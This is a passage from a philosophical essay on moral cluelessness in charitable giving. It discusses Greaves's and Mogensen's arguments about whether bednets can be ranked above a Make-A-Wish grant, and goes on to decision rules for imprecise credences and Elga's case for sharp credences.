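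Consequentialists also have replies to Lenman that don't require any principle of indifference. Slater discusses two in a 2026 paper in *The Journal of Ethics*. Consequentialists can accept that people are almost always ignorant of what is right, but deny that this makes consequentialism false. Or they can point to "closed scenarios", imaginary cases where an act can't have endless ramifications and consequentialists can still tell right from wrong. Slater doubts that either reply will satisfy many people. Neither would help someone who has to choose between two real grants.

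### Complex cluelessness and the bednets

Greaves thinks the matching stories run out in many of the decisions that altruists care about most. Two acts present a problem of complex cluelessness when they meet three conditions:

1. There are reasons to expect that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be much better.
2. There are also reasons to expect this of the other act.
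3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if people have a clear overall reason to think one act makes it more likely than the other does, even if it is very improbable either way. An effect can therefore be unforeseeable in her sense even if people have thought hard about it.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives away insecticide-treated bednets. In slides on the same argument, she supposes that $3,000 saves the life of one child under five. If the child lives another 60 years, that comes to about $50 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). Charity evaluators had fairly good data on malaria, and they used figures like these to rank the foundation among the best charities in the world. The standard calculation counted only the deaths that the nets prevented among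 young children.

Saving a child also affects other people. The most direct effect is on the size of the population, which rises by one for as long as the child lives and rises further if the child later has children. But parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer children. If the parents of 100 rescued children had 40 fewer births, the population would initially grow by 60, but if they had 120 fewer, it would shrink by 20. Researchers have tried to measure this response, but it is difficult to estimate.

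Greaves assumes for the sake of argument that the population grows, and asks whether that would be good. If the world is already overpopulated, another person may make life worse for everyone else, and these harms could exceed the benefit to the child. If it is underpopulated, the further effects of saving the child add to that benefit. Greaves thinks nobody can dismiss the pessimistic hypothesis or be confident that it is true.

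The nets may also have political effects. Greaves cites Emily Clough, who worried that when foreign donors pay for basic health services, governments of poor countries do less to provide good ones and citizens stop demanding them. According to the slides, saving lives may also change how rich a society becomes, and with it the risk of human extinction. Greaves is almost certain that these effects together are larger than the 60 years of life the child gains, but she cannot say whether they are good or bad, even in expectation.

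Some invented numbers show how much depends on the weighing. Let w be a donor's credence that the pessimists are right, in which case the further effects cost 400 healthy years. If they are wrong, the further effects add 300. The expected value of saving the child is then

60 + (1 − w) × 300 − w × 400 = 360 − 700w.

The result is +45 if w is 0.45 and −25 if w is 0.55. The malaria data, however good, don't help to choose between those two figures.

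### Why indifference does not settle the bednet case

Greaves argues that having reasons on both sides does not justify setting w at ½, because the situation is symmetrical only in a very abstract sense. The symmetry disappears once one looks at the reasons themselves. Moving one's hand might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, but keeping it still might do so too, and these two possibilities match exactly. The case for overpopulation has no such counterpart. It might rest on pressure on farmland and the climate, while the case for underpopulation might rest on the new ideas that more people produce. These claims depend on different evidence and could differ in strength by any amount. Nor is there a plausible rule that one should have equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. Juries often hear inconclusive arguments for guilt without having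 to conclude that the defendant is as likely guilty as not.

Even if the donor thought the further effects of bednets equally likely to be good or bad, she could not ignore them, because she would still need to know how large the good and bad effects would be. In the coffee-counter case, the same two futures, D and N, appear in both hypotheses with their places exchanged, so equal credences make the remote effects cancel in expectation. In the bednet case, the good and bad hypotheses describe different effects of different sizes. With the invented figures, setting w at ½ gives the further effects an expected value of −50 and leaves the total at +10. If the pessimistic loss were 500 instead of 400, the total would be −40.

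The AI safety grant from the beginning involves both kinds of cluelessness. Its possible effects on who is born are symmetric enough for the donor to set them aside. But she can't treat its effects on safety and on the speed of AI development as symmetric, because the first depends on how well a technique works and the second on how companies and investors respond to it.

Greaves thinks worries of this kind already affect how people give. Some who sympathise with effective altruism donate little because they want more confidence that their money will do good, though they don't believe it will do harm. Others give part of what they could, as a hedge. Giving less is an understandable way to limit a personal sacrifice that may turn out to be pointless, but it protects the world less than it seems to. If the nets do harm on balance, half as many nets will usually do about half as much harm. Giving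 less limits the size of a possible mistake but provides no evidence about whether the nets do more good than harm.

### Whether simple cases stay simple

Greaves's reply to Lenman succeeds only if there are enough cases of simple cluelessness. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If a stranger helps an old lady across the road, she may tell her grandchildren about it to encourage them to be kind. Children brought up this way may become more charitable adults, and more sympathetic to effective altruism. The small act of kindness would then lead to the kind of donations that Greaves treats as cases of complex cluelessness. Yim expects social science to find such chains of influence from most acts that affect others, and thinks at least one link in them will probably be complex.

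Readers discussing the paper online have made the same objection with other examples. One points out that a bystander who sees the old lady get help may come to regard kindness as more normal. It is much less plausible that seeing a kind act would make bystanders think unkindness is normal, so the two possibilities don't match. Another popular example of simple cluelessness is the choice between trying to conceive a child on a Tuesday and on a Wednesday. But an egg survives for only 12 to 24 hours, so waiting a day can mean no pregnancy that month. A later conception also shifts the likely day of birth, and hospitals may be more overworked on some weekdays than on others. Even two apparently identical chairs will differ in how near they are or how likely they are to have a splinter.

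Yim and the online critics agree about the examples but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Yim concludes that the problem Greaves confined to complex cases also affects simple ones, while the online critic who took the point furthest concludes that there was never a special category of problem. In this critic's view, people always have some evidence about remote effects, usually very weak, and should use all of it to estimate expected value as best they can. They needn't agonise over chairs, because they have better uses for the time it would take to compare them.

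That last argument explains why it is sensible to stop thinking about chairs, but it does not show that the neglected effects have an expected value of zero, or even a small one. Greaves could perhaps reply that her conditions require effects that are substantially better, and that the old lady's influence on charity is too slight to qualify. But a slight influence can matter when the stakes are large. Suppose helping her has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to one more donation that saves a child, and the further effects of that donation amount to 300 healthy years in one direction or the other. The expected effect of helping her is then 0.0003 healthy years, or about two and a half hours. This could easily exceed the value of a safe crossing, and as in the bednet case, nobody knows whether it would be good or bad.

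So the objection seems right about acts. There may be no ordinary act whose remote effects are all symmetrical, and Greaves was too quick to treat helping the old lady as one. The objection is weaker against the distinction between effects. The chain from a few seconds' delay to a different conception still has a counterpart in the opposite direction, whereas the chain from kindness to charity does not. Lenman's argument relied mainly on changes in who is born, and Greaves's reply to that part still holds. But she can't promise that foreseeable effects will decide the matter once people set those changes aside.

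### Everyday choices

Greaves raises a related doubt herself, because cases that meet her three conditions are everywhere. A government deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools has good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. So does a person deciding whether to have children, which degree to take, how much to spend on clothes or whether to give up caffeine. Yet most people learn to make such choices with some arbitrariness and what they call sensible judgement, and someone who couldn't decide whenever the arguments were inconclusive would seem ill.

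Greaves sees two possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps the distress that altruists feel is also excessive, and they should choose a charity as they would choose a degree. Or perhaps something other than the three conditions makes the charity cases distressing.

People treat the cases on her list very differently. Many agonise over going to war but few over caffeine, which suggests that the size of the stakes matters. The purpose of the choice may matter too. Greaves suggests that cluelessness is especially galling to effective altruists because they are making a voluntary sacrifice whose whole point is to do the most good. Someone who takes a job for its salary and pleasant colleagues still has those reasons if its effects on the distant future are unknown, but a donor who gives up $3,000 purely to improve the world has no other reason to give.

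People's calm about everyday choices is also weak evidence that they have nothing to worry about. They may be calm only because they never consider how their choice of job affects the next thousand years. An impartial altruist who did consider it would have the same difficulty with her career as with her donations.

### Comparison with Bostrom

One could describe Greaves's complex problem as a more exact reformulation of Bostrom's. Both concern altruists who find strong considerations on each side and can't tell whether the overall effect of their actions is good or bad. Greaves may well have known Bostrom's ideas, since both worked at Oxford, but the paper contains no evidence that she started from them. She presents her argument as a response to Lenman, and her reference list includes nothing by Bostrom.

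On Bostrom's deliberation ladders, a person reaches a definite verdict at each step and gives it up on meeting the next argument, whereas Greaves's donor has all the arguments in front of her at once and never reaches a verdict. In Bostrom's picture, the danger seems to be stopping too soon, so he recommends more analysis. More analysis might also help Greaves's donor, for instance by showing how families respond when fewer children die. But she could learn every fact researchers are likely to discover and still not know how to weigh a change in population against a change in politics.

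Bostrom's talk contains something close to Greaves's predicament. He described "crucial consideration components", which are arguments or facts that don't overturn anything by themselves but have a substantial chance of being central to an argument that does. Someone who finds one suspects that it is important but isn't sure what to make of it. The overpopulation hypothesis is like this for a donor who can neither dismiss nor accept it.

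Bostrom's wider worry concerns considerations that nobody has found yet. He gave the example that if insects are sentient, there are so many of them that the effects of human policies on insects might outweigh the effects on people. This could matter for bednets, because treated nets kill mosquitoes. A donor who had somehow settled every question about population and politics, but had never thought about insects, would have solved Greaves's problem but would still face Bostrom's.

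Greaves's defence of indifference does not justify treating undiscovered considerations as a case of simple cluelessness, in which they are as likely to favour the nets as to count against them. The defence depends on being able to see that each story has an equally plausible counterpart, and nobody can compare stories that nobody has thought of.

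## Imprecise credences and Mogensen's case against charity rankings

With the invented figures for bednets, a donor should buy the nets if her credence that the pessimists are right about population is 0.45, but not if it is 0.55. The evidence gives no reason to choose one number over the other, so Greaves considers whether a rational donor might have no exact credence. Mogensen builds on this idea in a 2019 working paper, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2020. He argues that someone who wants to do as much good as possible need not prefer a charity that protects children from malaria to one that lets a sick child be a superhero for a day.

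Mogensen wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed earlier, on 16 April 2024.

### Why a single number may be too exact

Orthodox probability theory requires a person's confidence in a claim to be an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) shows how demanding this is with the claim that the average temperature of the earth's surface will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone whose confidence is 0.75, rather than 0.7497 or 0.75001, must think the rise exactly as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify such an exact opinion.

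Someone who thinks rational credences are always exact can explain people's lack of exact credences by their limited powers of calculation and introspection. Defenders of imprecise credences think the evidence itself is the problem, and that even a perfect reasoner should sometimes lack an exact credence. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined a coin, and one reports that it is biased towards heads and the other towards tails. A credence of 0.5 in heads would be the same as one's credence for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, although the evidence in the two cases is very different.

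A defender of exact credences can reply that the difference shows up in how people learn. One more head should hardly change a credence that rests on a hundred tosses, but it might change the other one a lot. This is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin, because the two bets have the same expected value if both credences are 0.5.

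Greaves thinks someone who knows nothing about a coin should have a credence of exactly ½ in heads, so she can't treat every lack of evidence as a reason for imprecision. Her argument concerns cases like the bednets, where there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts. She suggests that if the evidence doesn't support one set of exact credences more than certain others, rationality may require the donor to stay neutral among them.

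Philosophers represent this neutrality with a set of probability functions, called the donor's representor. Each function gives an exact probability to every claim the donor has beliefs about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members all have exact opinions. When the donor learns something, every member updates in the standard way. She is more confident of one claim than of another if all the members are, and if they disagree, she has no settled view about which is more likely.

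For instance, the donor considering the AI safety grant might have a representor whose functions together cover every probability from 0.5 to 0.6 for the good outcome. With her original figures, the expected value of the grant runs from −100 to +120. Even the most careful introspection would not reveal an exact credence within that range, because she doesn't have one.

A representor doesn't remove all false precision, because the donor still has to say why the range stops at exactly 0.6. Mogensen suggests treating the edge of the set as vague, so that a function can belong to it to some degree. A harder problem is how wide the range should be. The widest possible range would prevent her from learning anything, even though it looks modest. Suppose she finds evidence that is four times as likely if the grant will do good as if it will do harm. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes a range from about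 0.31 to 0.97. But a range from 0 to 1 doesn't change, since some functions in it start arbitrarily close to 0. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and to avoid it, a case for cluelessness needs a representor that is wide but not the widest possible.

### Rules for choosing with a representor

Suppose a donor can either buy bednets or pay for a sick child's wish, and that the nets save one life more than the wish does. Her representor contains just three functions. On the first, buying the nets lowers the risk of human extinction by 10^-15, or one in a quadrillion, compared with granting the wish. On the second, the risk is the same either way. On the third, buying the nets raises it by 10^-15. If humanity survives, the future will hold 10^16 lives. Counting a life that never begins as equal to a life lost, a change of 10^-15 in the risk is worth

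10^-15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

The nets' advantage over the wish, in expected lives, is therefore

- 1 + 10 = +11 on the first function,
- 1 + 0 = +1 on the second,
- 1 − 10 = −9 on the third.

The donor can't maximise expected value, because each act has three expected values. Decision theorists have proposed several other rules, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares many of them. The names vary between papers. Greaves's "liberal criterion" is the rule that Mogensen and Troffaes call maximality, whereas Mogensen's "liberal rule" is what Troffaes calls E-admissibility. The table uses the standard names, maximality and E-admissibility, and adds Greaves's other two criteria.

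| Rule | When an act is permitted | Result for nets and wish |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No single alternative has a higher expected value on every function | Both permitted |
| E-admissibility | On at least one function, no alternative has a higher expected value | Both permitted |
| Restrictive criterion | On every function, no alternative has a higher expected value | Neither permitted |
| Supervaluational criterion | Determinately permitted if, on every function, no alternative does better; determinately forbidden if, on every function, some alternative does better; otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate for both |
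| Γ-maximin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as the lowest of any alternative | Depends on more than the differences |
| Γ-maximax | Its highest expected value is at least as high as the highest of any alternative | Depends on more than the differences |

Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, because unless nets are better than the wish on every function, the wish is at least as good on at least one. They can disagree when there are three or more options.

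Greaves's wording of the supervaluational criterion is ambiguous. It could mean that an act is determinately permitted whenever no single alternative beats it on every function. Both acts in the example would then be determinately permitted, which doesn't fit the rest of her discussion, so the table gives the reading that does fit.

### Explaining the discomfort

Greaves wants a rule that explains why altruists find these choices so uncomfortable. Maximality permits both acts, so the donor may pick one arbitrarily. But people often make arbitrary choices without distress. In a philosophical story, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Most people would simply pick one. If the donor's problem is only that both acts are permitted, her choice should be just as easy.

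Maximality can distinguish the two cases. Adding a handful of hay to one pile gives the ass a reason to choose it. But if the nets saved two more lives than the wish, rather than one, the differences would be +12, +2 and −8, and maximality would still permit both acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incomparable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. A defender of maximality can therefore say that the donor's position differs from the ass's. It is less clear that this explains her discomfort, since she still knows that neither choice would be wrong.

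The restrictive criterion permits neither act, so whatever the donor does is wrong. Moral dilemmas usually distress people because every option involves something terrible, such as killing one person or letting several others die. Buying nets and granting a wish, however, are both kind. Greaves adds that if a theory implies that both options are wrong and gives no further guidance, the donor can again pick arbitrarily.

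The supervaluational criterion gives a better explanation. On each of the three functions, exactly one of the acts is permitted, so it is determinately true that one of them is wrong, but indeterminate which one. A conscientious donor wants to do what is permitted and must choose an act, but there is no definite fact about which act is permitted. Greaves finds this the most promising account of the discomfort, though she describes her exploration as very preliminary. She also cites the philosopher Williams, who argues that merely knowing one's act is indeterminately permissible isn't enough to produce such distress.

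The account also predicts too much discomfort, since choosing a degree often has the same structure and most people do it calmly. Nor does the account give the donor any guidance, whereas maximality at least implies that she may choose either option.

### Mogensen's argument about two charities

In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children, turned a boy named Miles Scott into "Batkid" for a day. He had just completed treatment for leukaemia. Thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco to watch him and an actor dressed as Batman rescue a damsel in distress and foil a bank robbery. The day cost the city about $105,000, which two philanthropists covered. The charity's average wish costs about $7,500. According to the 2018 estimates that Mogensen cites, the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for slightly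 under $4,500.

The philosopher Peter Singer doubts the wisdom of spending so much on a wish. He writes that effective altruists know that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that a qualification is missing, namely "all else being equal". All else is not equal if the two donations have different effects on the rest of history. His argument runs roughly as follows:

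1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible long-term effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational donor's representor contains at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
3. An act is permitted unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the representor.
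4. An impartial donor choosing between these two charities may therefore give to either.

To support the first step, Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom. On a conservative projection of the number of future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies a future of about 10^16 lives, the figure in the example, so saving one life is worth as much as reducing the risk by 10^-16. If the nets save one more life than the wish, they are better on every function only if, on every function, they raise the risk by less than 10^-16. Nobody has evidence about extinction that is nearly this precise.

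For the second step, Mogensen examines the evidence on population in more depth than Greaves does. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now will reduce the population. Many studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. Some studies compare countries, while others follow households or use natural experiments, and each method has weaknesses.

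The evidence on whether population growth would be good also conflicts. A British parliamentary group warned in 2007 that rapid growth in the poorest countries would make international development goals difficult or impossible to meet. But one study of European farming found that when people temporarily outgrew their food supply, they invented ways to produce more. If extra lives worth living are good in themselves, as several philosophers argue, a larger population could be better even if people were worse off on average.

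Reducing malaria may also speed up economic growth by improving children's development, though economists disagree about the evidence. All these changes probably affect the risk of extinction a little, and Mogensen sees no way to tell whether they raise or lower it.

Mogensen claims only that the third premise, maximality, is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out. He therefore advises against drawing any conclusion inconsistent with it. His argument shows only that nobody can be sure the donor ought to prefer the nets. Showing that she may give to either charity would require maximality to be true. The more modest conclusion is still a problem for people who present their charity rankings as the answer to what does the most good.

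### Maximality or E-admissibility

The main attraction of maximality is that it doesn't invent a preference where the donor has none. Its main drawback is that it can permit an act that isn't best on any function. Suppose she can also fund a family planning programme. With invented numbers, and with the wish as the zero point on each function, her options might look like this:

| Option | First function | Second function | Third function |
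|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | +11 | +1 | −9 |
| Family planning | −5 | −2 | +6 |
| Wish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nets are best on the first two functions. On the third, population growth is dangerous, so family planning is best. Maximality still permits the wish, because neither of the other options beats it on all three functions. E-admissibility forbids it, because on each function some other option is better. This seems a reasonable objection to the wish, so Mogensen needs a reason to prefer maximality.

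His first reason comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between bet A, which pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and bet B, which pays $100 if it is black. For a second draw, you choose between bet C, which pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and bet D, which pays $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people choose A and D, because they know the chances of winning those bets are ⅓ and ⅔. But A is better than B only if red is more likely than black, and D is better than C only if black is more likely than red, so no single probability function can make both choices better.

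Mogensen holds that if it is rational to prefer known chances in this way, that supports maximality, which permits the pattern, over E-admissibility, which doesn't. This claim needs qualifying, because each choice taken separately is between two bets, and the two rules agree about such choices. Some functions in the representor make A better than B and others make D better than C, so E-admissibility permits each choice.

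The rules give different verdicts only if you choose both bets together. A and D together have an expected value of $100, whatever the proportion of black balls. Whenever a function gives red and black different probabilities, some other pair has a higher expected value. E-admissibility therefore permits A and D only if the representor contains a function on which red and black are equally likely, and on that function every pair has the same expected value. Maximality permits A and D even if the representor contains no such function.

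So maximality has only a small advantage here. Neither rule makes A preferable to B, since that would require A to be better on every function. The evidence about human preferences is also less clear than it once seemed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments in which the pattern was rarer than usually assumed. It also reports the suggestion that people avoid the unknown proportion because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them.

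Mogensen's other reason is that, under E-admissibility, comparing options two at a time doesn't settle the choice among three. The rule permits the wish if the only alternative is nets, or if the only alternative is family planning, but not if both are available. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, defends maximality partly by setting out conditions that a sensible rule should meet. One is that someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are on the menu.

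This condition is attractive for steak but less so for the wish, which survives the two comparisons for different reasons. The wish beats the nets only on the third function and family planning only on the first two, so when both alternatives are available, it is not best on any function. A donor could reasonably rule out the wish in that case and reject Bradley's condition for choices of this kind.

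Bradley also concedes that maximality may be too permissive. His example is a coin of completely unknown bias. You can have £1 if the next toss lands heads or, to put a number on his example, £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is better only if the coin lands heads at least 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the representor includes a function on which the coin always lands heads, that function values the second bet at a penny more, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility permits it too, because there are only two options. On either rule, one function is enough to make an act permissible, however extreme that function is. The donor can fairly ask whether the function that favours Make-A-Wish is similarly extreme.

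### Judging acts by their worst expected value

Γ-maximin is more decisive than either rule. It requires the donor to choose the act whose lowest expected value is higher. To apply it, she needs to know each act's expected value on every probability function, not just the differences between the acts.

If the expected value of the wish is 0 on all three functions, the values for the nets are +11, +1 and −9. Γ-maximin compares the lowest values, so it requires the wish, by 0 to −9. But the functions may also differ on how well the future will go whichever act is chosen. If the wish has values of 0, 20 and 40, the nets have values of 11, 21 and 31. The differences between the acts are the same as before, but Γ-maximin now requires the nets, by 11 to 0. Γ-maximax, which compares the highest values, switches the other way, from the nets (by 11 to 0) to the wish (by 40 to 31).

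In reality, any two functions' estimates of humanity's prospects will probably differ by far more than a few lives. Both acts will then have their lowest value on whichever function gives the future the lowest expected value, and Γ-maximin will recommend the act that does better on that function. There is no obvious reason to use that function to estimate the effects of bednets.

Mogensen objects to the rule because it requires people to act as if their worst estimate were correct. He says rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't demand it. He also cites a proof that the rule violates the plausible principle that if you know you will prefer one option to another whatever you learn about some question, you should prefer it now.

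A puzzle by Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can be adapted to show how this happens. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about. They write either the claim or its denial, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. They paint over the original markings so you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is ½ on every function, so a bet that pays $100 on heads has an expected value of $50 and ranks above a certain $40 under Γ-maximin.

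The coin then lands with the claim facing up, which means it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in heads must now match your credence in the claim. If that credence runs from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value of the bet is $0, and you prefer the $40. The same happens if the denial faces up. You therefore know before the toss that looking at the coin will make you take the $40, and by your present standards it is worth paying almost $10 not to look. Maximality permits both the bet and the $40 after you look, so it may permit you to avoid the information, but it doesn't require you to.

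White took this widening of the credence, known as dilation, as an objection to imprecise credences in general. Defenders reply that the face of the coin is evidence about heads for anyone with an opinion on the claim, and that the credence functions differ on whether it supports heads or tails. This makes the result less mysterious, though it is still odd to know in advance that the observation will make one's opinion about heads vaguer.

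Γ-maximin does better than maximality in some sequences of bets, where maximality permits a person to pass up a sure gain. Critics have used such sequences to argue against imprecise credences themselves. Mogensen accepts that other rules do better than maximality in one respect or another, but knows of none that is better overall.

### How far the result extends

Real donors can choose among thousands of charities, and adding options can change what maximality permits. Suppose another health charity saves two more lives than the wish and has the same effect on extinction as the wish on every function. It is then better than the wish by two lives on all three functions, so maximality now forbids the wish. Maximality still permits the nets, which are better than the new charity on the first function. A donor could therefore be free to choose Make-A-Wish over the Against Malaria Foundation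 when they are the only options, but not when a charity like this one is also available.

Mogensen acknowledges this but doubts that the charities evaluators now recommend will have this effect. Nobody can tell whether treating children for worms or giving money to poor families makes extinction slightly more or less likely than granting wishes does. He conjectures that none of these charities would beat Make-A-Wish on every function, just as the nets don't. He also doubts that maximality would require donors to fund work aimed directly at the far future, since there is even less evidence that such work succeeds.

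The argument might be less effective with E-admissibility, as the family planning example shows. Suppose the nets look bad on some function because they increase the population and a larger population is harmful. Then a programme that slows population growth should do more good on that function than a day as a superhero. If some alternative beat the wish in this way on every function where the nets look bad, the wish would never be best, and E-admissibility would forbid it.

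But Mogensen is not convinced that suitable alternatives exist. Many sensible programmes have turned out to do nothing or make things worse, and a family planning programme could have side effects as uncertain as those of the nets. Even if he is wrong, E-admissibility would not restore the usual ranking. In the example, it permits both nets and family planning, although the two have opposite effects under one of the probability functions. The rule could show that wishes are a poor use of an altruist's money, but not that nets are a good one.

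### What Mogensen cannot prove

According to the second premise, a rational donor's representor contains a function on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Mogensen admits that he can't prove this, partly because there is no accepted theory of how evidence determines the width of a representor. White discussed the proposal that credences should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. This would make many representors very wide, but James Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose an urn contains biased coins, and every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. A coin drawn at random could have any chance of landing heads, but because the biases are balanced, your credence in heads should be exactly ½. Joyce doesn't offer a specific replacement.

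Even if we had a good theory, we might not be able to apply it. Some philosophers argue that we are not always in a position to know what our evidence is. If so, a donor could follow her evidence perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a given function belongs in her representor. For these reasons, Mogensen relies largely on intuition. He thinks the intuition is strong and common enough that the burden of proof falls on those who deny it.

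How plausible it is depends on how much a donation could affect the risk of extinction. Suppose that buying the nets, compared with granting the wish, either raises or lowers the risk by 10^-12, which is worth 10,000 lives, and let q be the probability that it raises it. If the nets also save one more life, their expected advantage is

1 + (1 − q) × 10,000 − q × 10,000 = 10,001 − 20,000q.

This is negative when q is greater than 0.50005. A donor who is sure that no reasonable function puts q above that figure is claiming to know something nobody can measure. But if the effect on the risk can't be larger than 10^-17, it can't outweigh even one life, and Mogensen's argument fails however uncertain the donor is about the direction. None of the evidence he reviews directly supports a particular size for the effect. He expects it to be extremely small, though he points out that even changes far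 smaller than 10^-17 matter if one gives some credence to projections of a much larger future.

Mogensen himself is inclined to believe all of effective altruists' usual conclusions about charity. He compares his argument to other sceptical arguments that philosophers can't refute but don't accept. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, complains that Mogensen gives no reason for this inclination, which looks arbitrary if the argument is sound. Buhler also thinks Mogensen understates the uncertainty by leaving out crucial considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

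The first complaint is fair. The obvious reason to rank bed nets above wishes is that nets save children's lives, but according to the first premise this accounts for very little of the difference in expected value. Someone who is surer of the ranking than of the premises may still infer that at least one premise is false, but she then has to decide which. She could replace maximality, but E-admissibility gives the same result for these two charities, and Γ-maximin might recommend either, depending on the lowest expected value each charity receives from any of her probability functions. If she wants to keep both the ranking and her concern for the far future, she has more reason to question whether a rational donor's credences should be imprecise.

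## The defence of acting on a single best estimate

A donor who rejects imprecise credences can say that her only problem is great uncertainty about the future. Greaves calls this the sceptical response to complex cluelessness and concedes that it may be correct. On this view, a rational donor settles by whatever means on one exact credence for each relevant possibility, then picks the act with the highest expected value. Consequences can then guide her as they do in any other decision, and she has no rational basis for the discomfort that Greaves wanted to explain.

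With the invented bednet figures, the expected value of saving a child is 360 − 700w healthy years, where w is the donor's credence that the pessimists are right about population. If she settles on w = 0.5, the expected value is +10 healthy years, so she should buy the nets.

The view comes in two versions. In the first, any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, though people may be unable to tell which. In the second, the same evidence permits several. Two donors who have read the same studies could then rationally put w at 0.50 and 0.53. The resulting values are +10 and −11, so the first donor should buy nets and the second should not.

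### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) gives the best-known argument for exact credences in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. He admits that exact numbers can look wrong, for instance when a stranger has pulled toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag and you wonder how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. But he thinks nobody has a good account of how a person without exact credences should act, and he tries to show this with two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

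- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know from the start that someone will offer you bet A and, straight after you decide, bet B. You care only about money and will learn nothing about H in between. If you take both bets, you win $15 on one and lose $10 on the other, so you are certain to gain $5. Elga's main premise is that refusing both would be irrational, because you would gain nothing when you could have had a certain $5.

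Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the arithmetic. If your credence in H is x, then

EV(A) = 15(1 − x) − 10x = 15 − 25x,

EV(B) = 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10.

Bet A is worth taking if x is below 0.6, and bet B is worth taking if x is above 0.4. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with an exact credence will never refuse both bets.

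If your credence covers the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A runs from +12.50 to −5, and that of bet B from −7.50 to +10. Maximality forbids an act only if some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the representor, so you may refuse bet A and, a minute later, refuse bet B too.

This happens only because the bets come one after the other. If you had to decide on both at once, maximality would forbid refusing both, since taking both is better by $5 on every function. A defender of imprecise credences can therefore reply that people should judge a known sequence of choices as a whole. On this view, before the first bet you should rule out refusing both, choose one of the remaining plans, and then keep to it.

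Elga considers this reply and rejects it. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one situation she has refused bet A and now faces bet B. In another she faces bet B alone. Her beliefs about the weather are the same in both, and so is the money she could win or lose from this point. Elga concludes that if she may refuse bet B in one situation, she may refuse it in the other. She could adopt a rule against breaking plans, but Elga finds such a bare rule no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He also rejects the idea that refusing bet A should narrow her credence in rain to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, because by the same reasoning putting on a rain poncho would be a reason to expect rain.

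In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions. Elga had already conceded in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument does not work against Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the highest worst-case expected value. Someone who follows this rule can predict her own choices. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while bet A alone has a worst case of −$5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, whose worst case is then −$7.50. So at the start she is choosing between $5 and nothing, and she takes both bets.

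Mahtani thinks this defence misdescribes people with imprecise credences. When they are offered a bet whose odds fall inside their range, they decide on a whim, and might decide differently a few minutes later with the same evidence. So they can't predict what they will do about bet B in the way the defence requires. She thinks the appeal to plans may survive this objection, since a person could choose on a whim in most cases and still keep to a plan when a series of bets requires one.

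A donor can face choices like these bets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project saves 15 lives if faster AI development is harmful and causes 10 deaths if it isn't, while a second saves 15 lives if it isn't harmful and causes 10 deaths if it is. Funding both saves a net five lives either way, so turning them down one after the other would be a mistake. Maximality permits this mistake but doesn't require it, and the donor can avoid it by considering her grants together.

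Elga's argument is less useful to a donor who can fund only one project. It gives her a reason to have some exact credence, but a credence of 0.1 would keep her from refusing both bets just as well as 0.8 would, and the two would lead her to fund different projects.

### Money pumps

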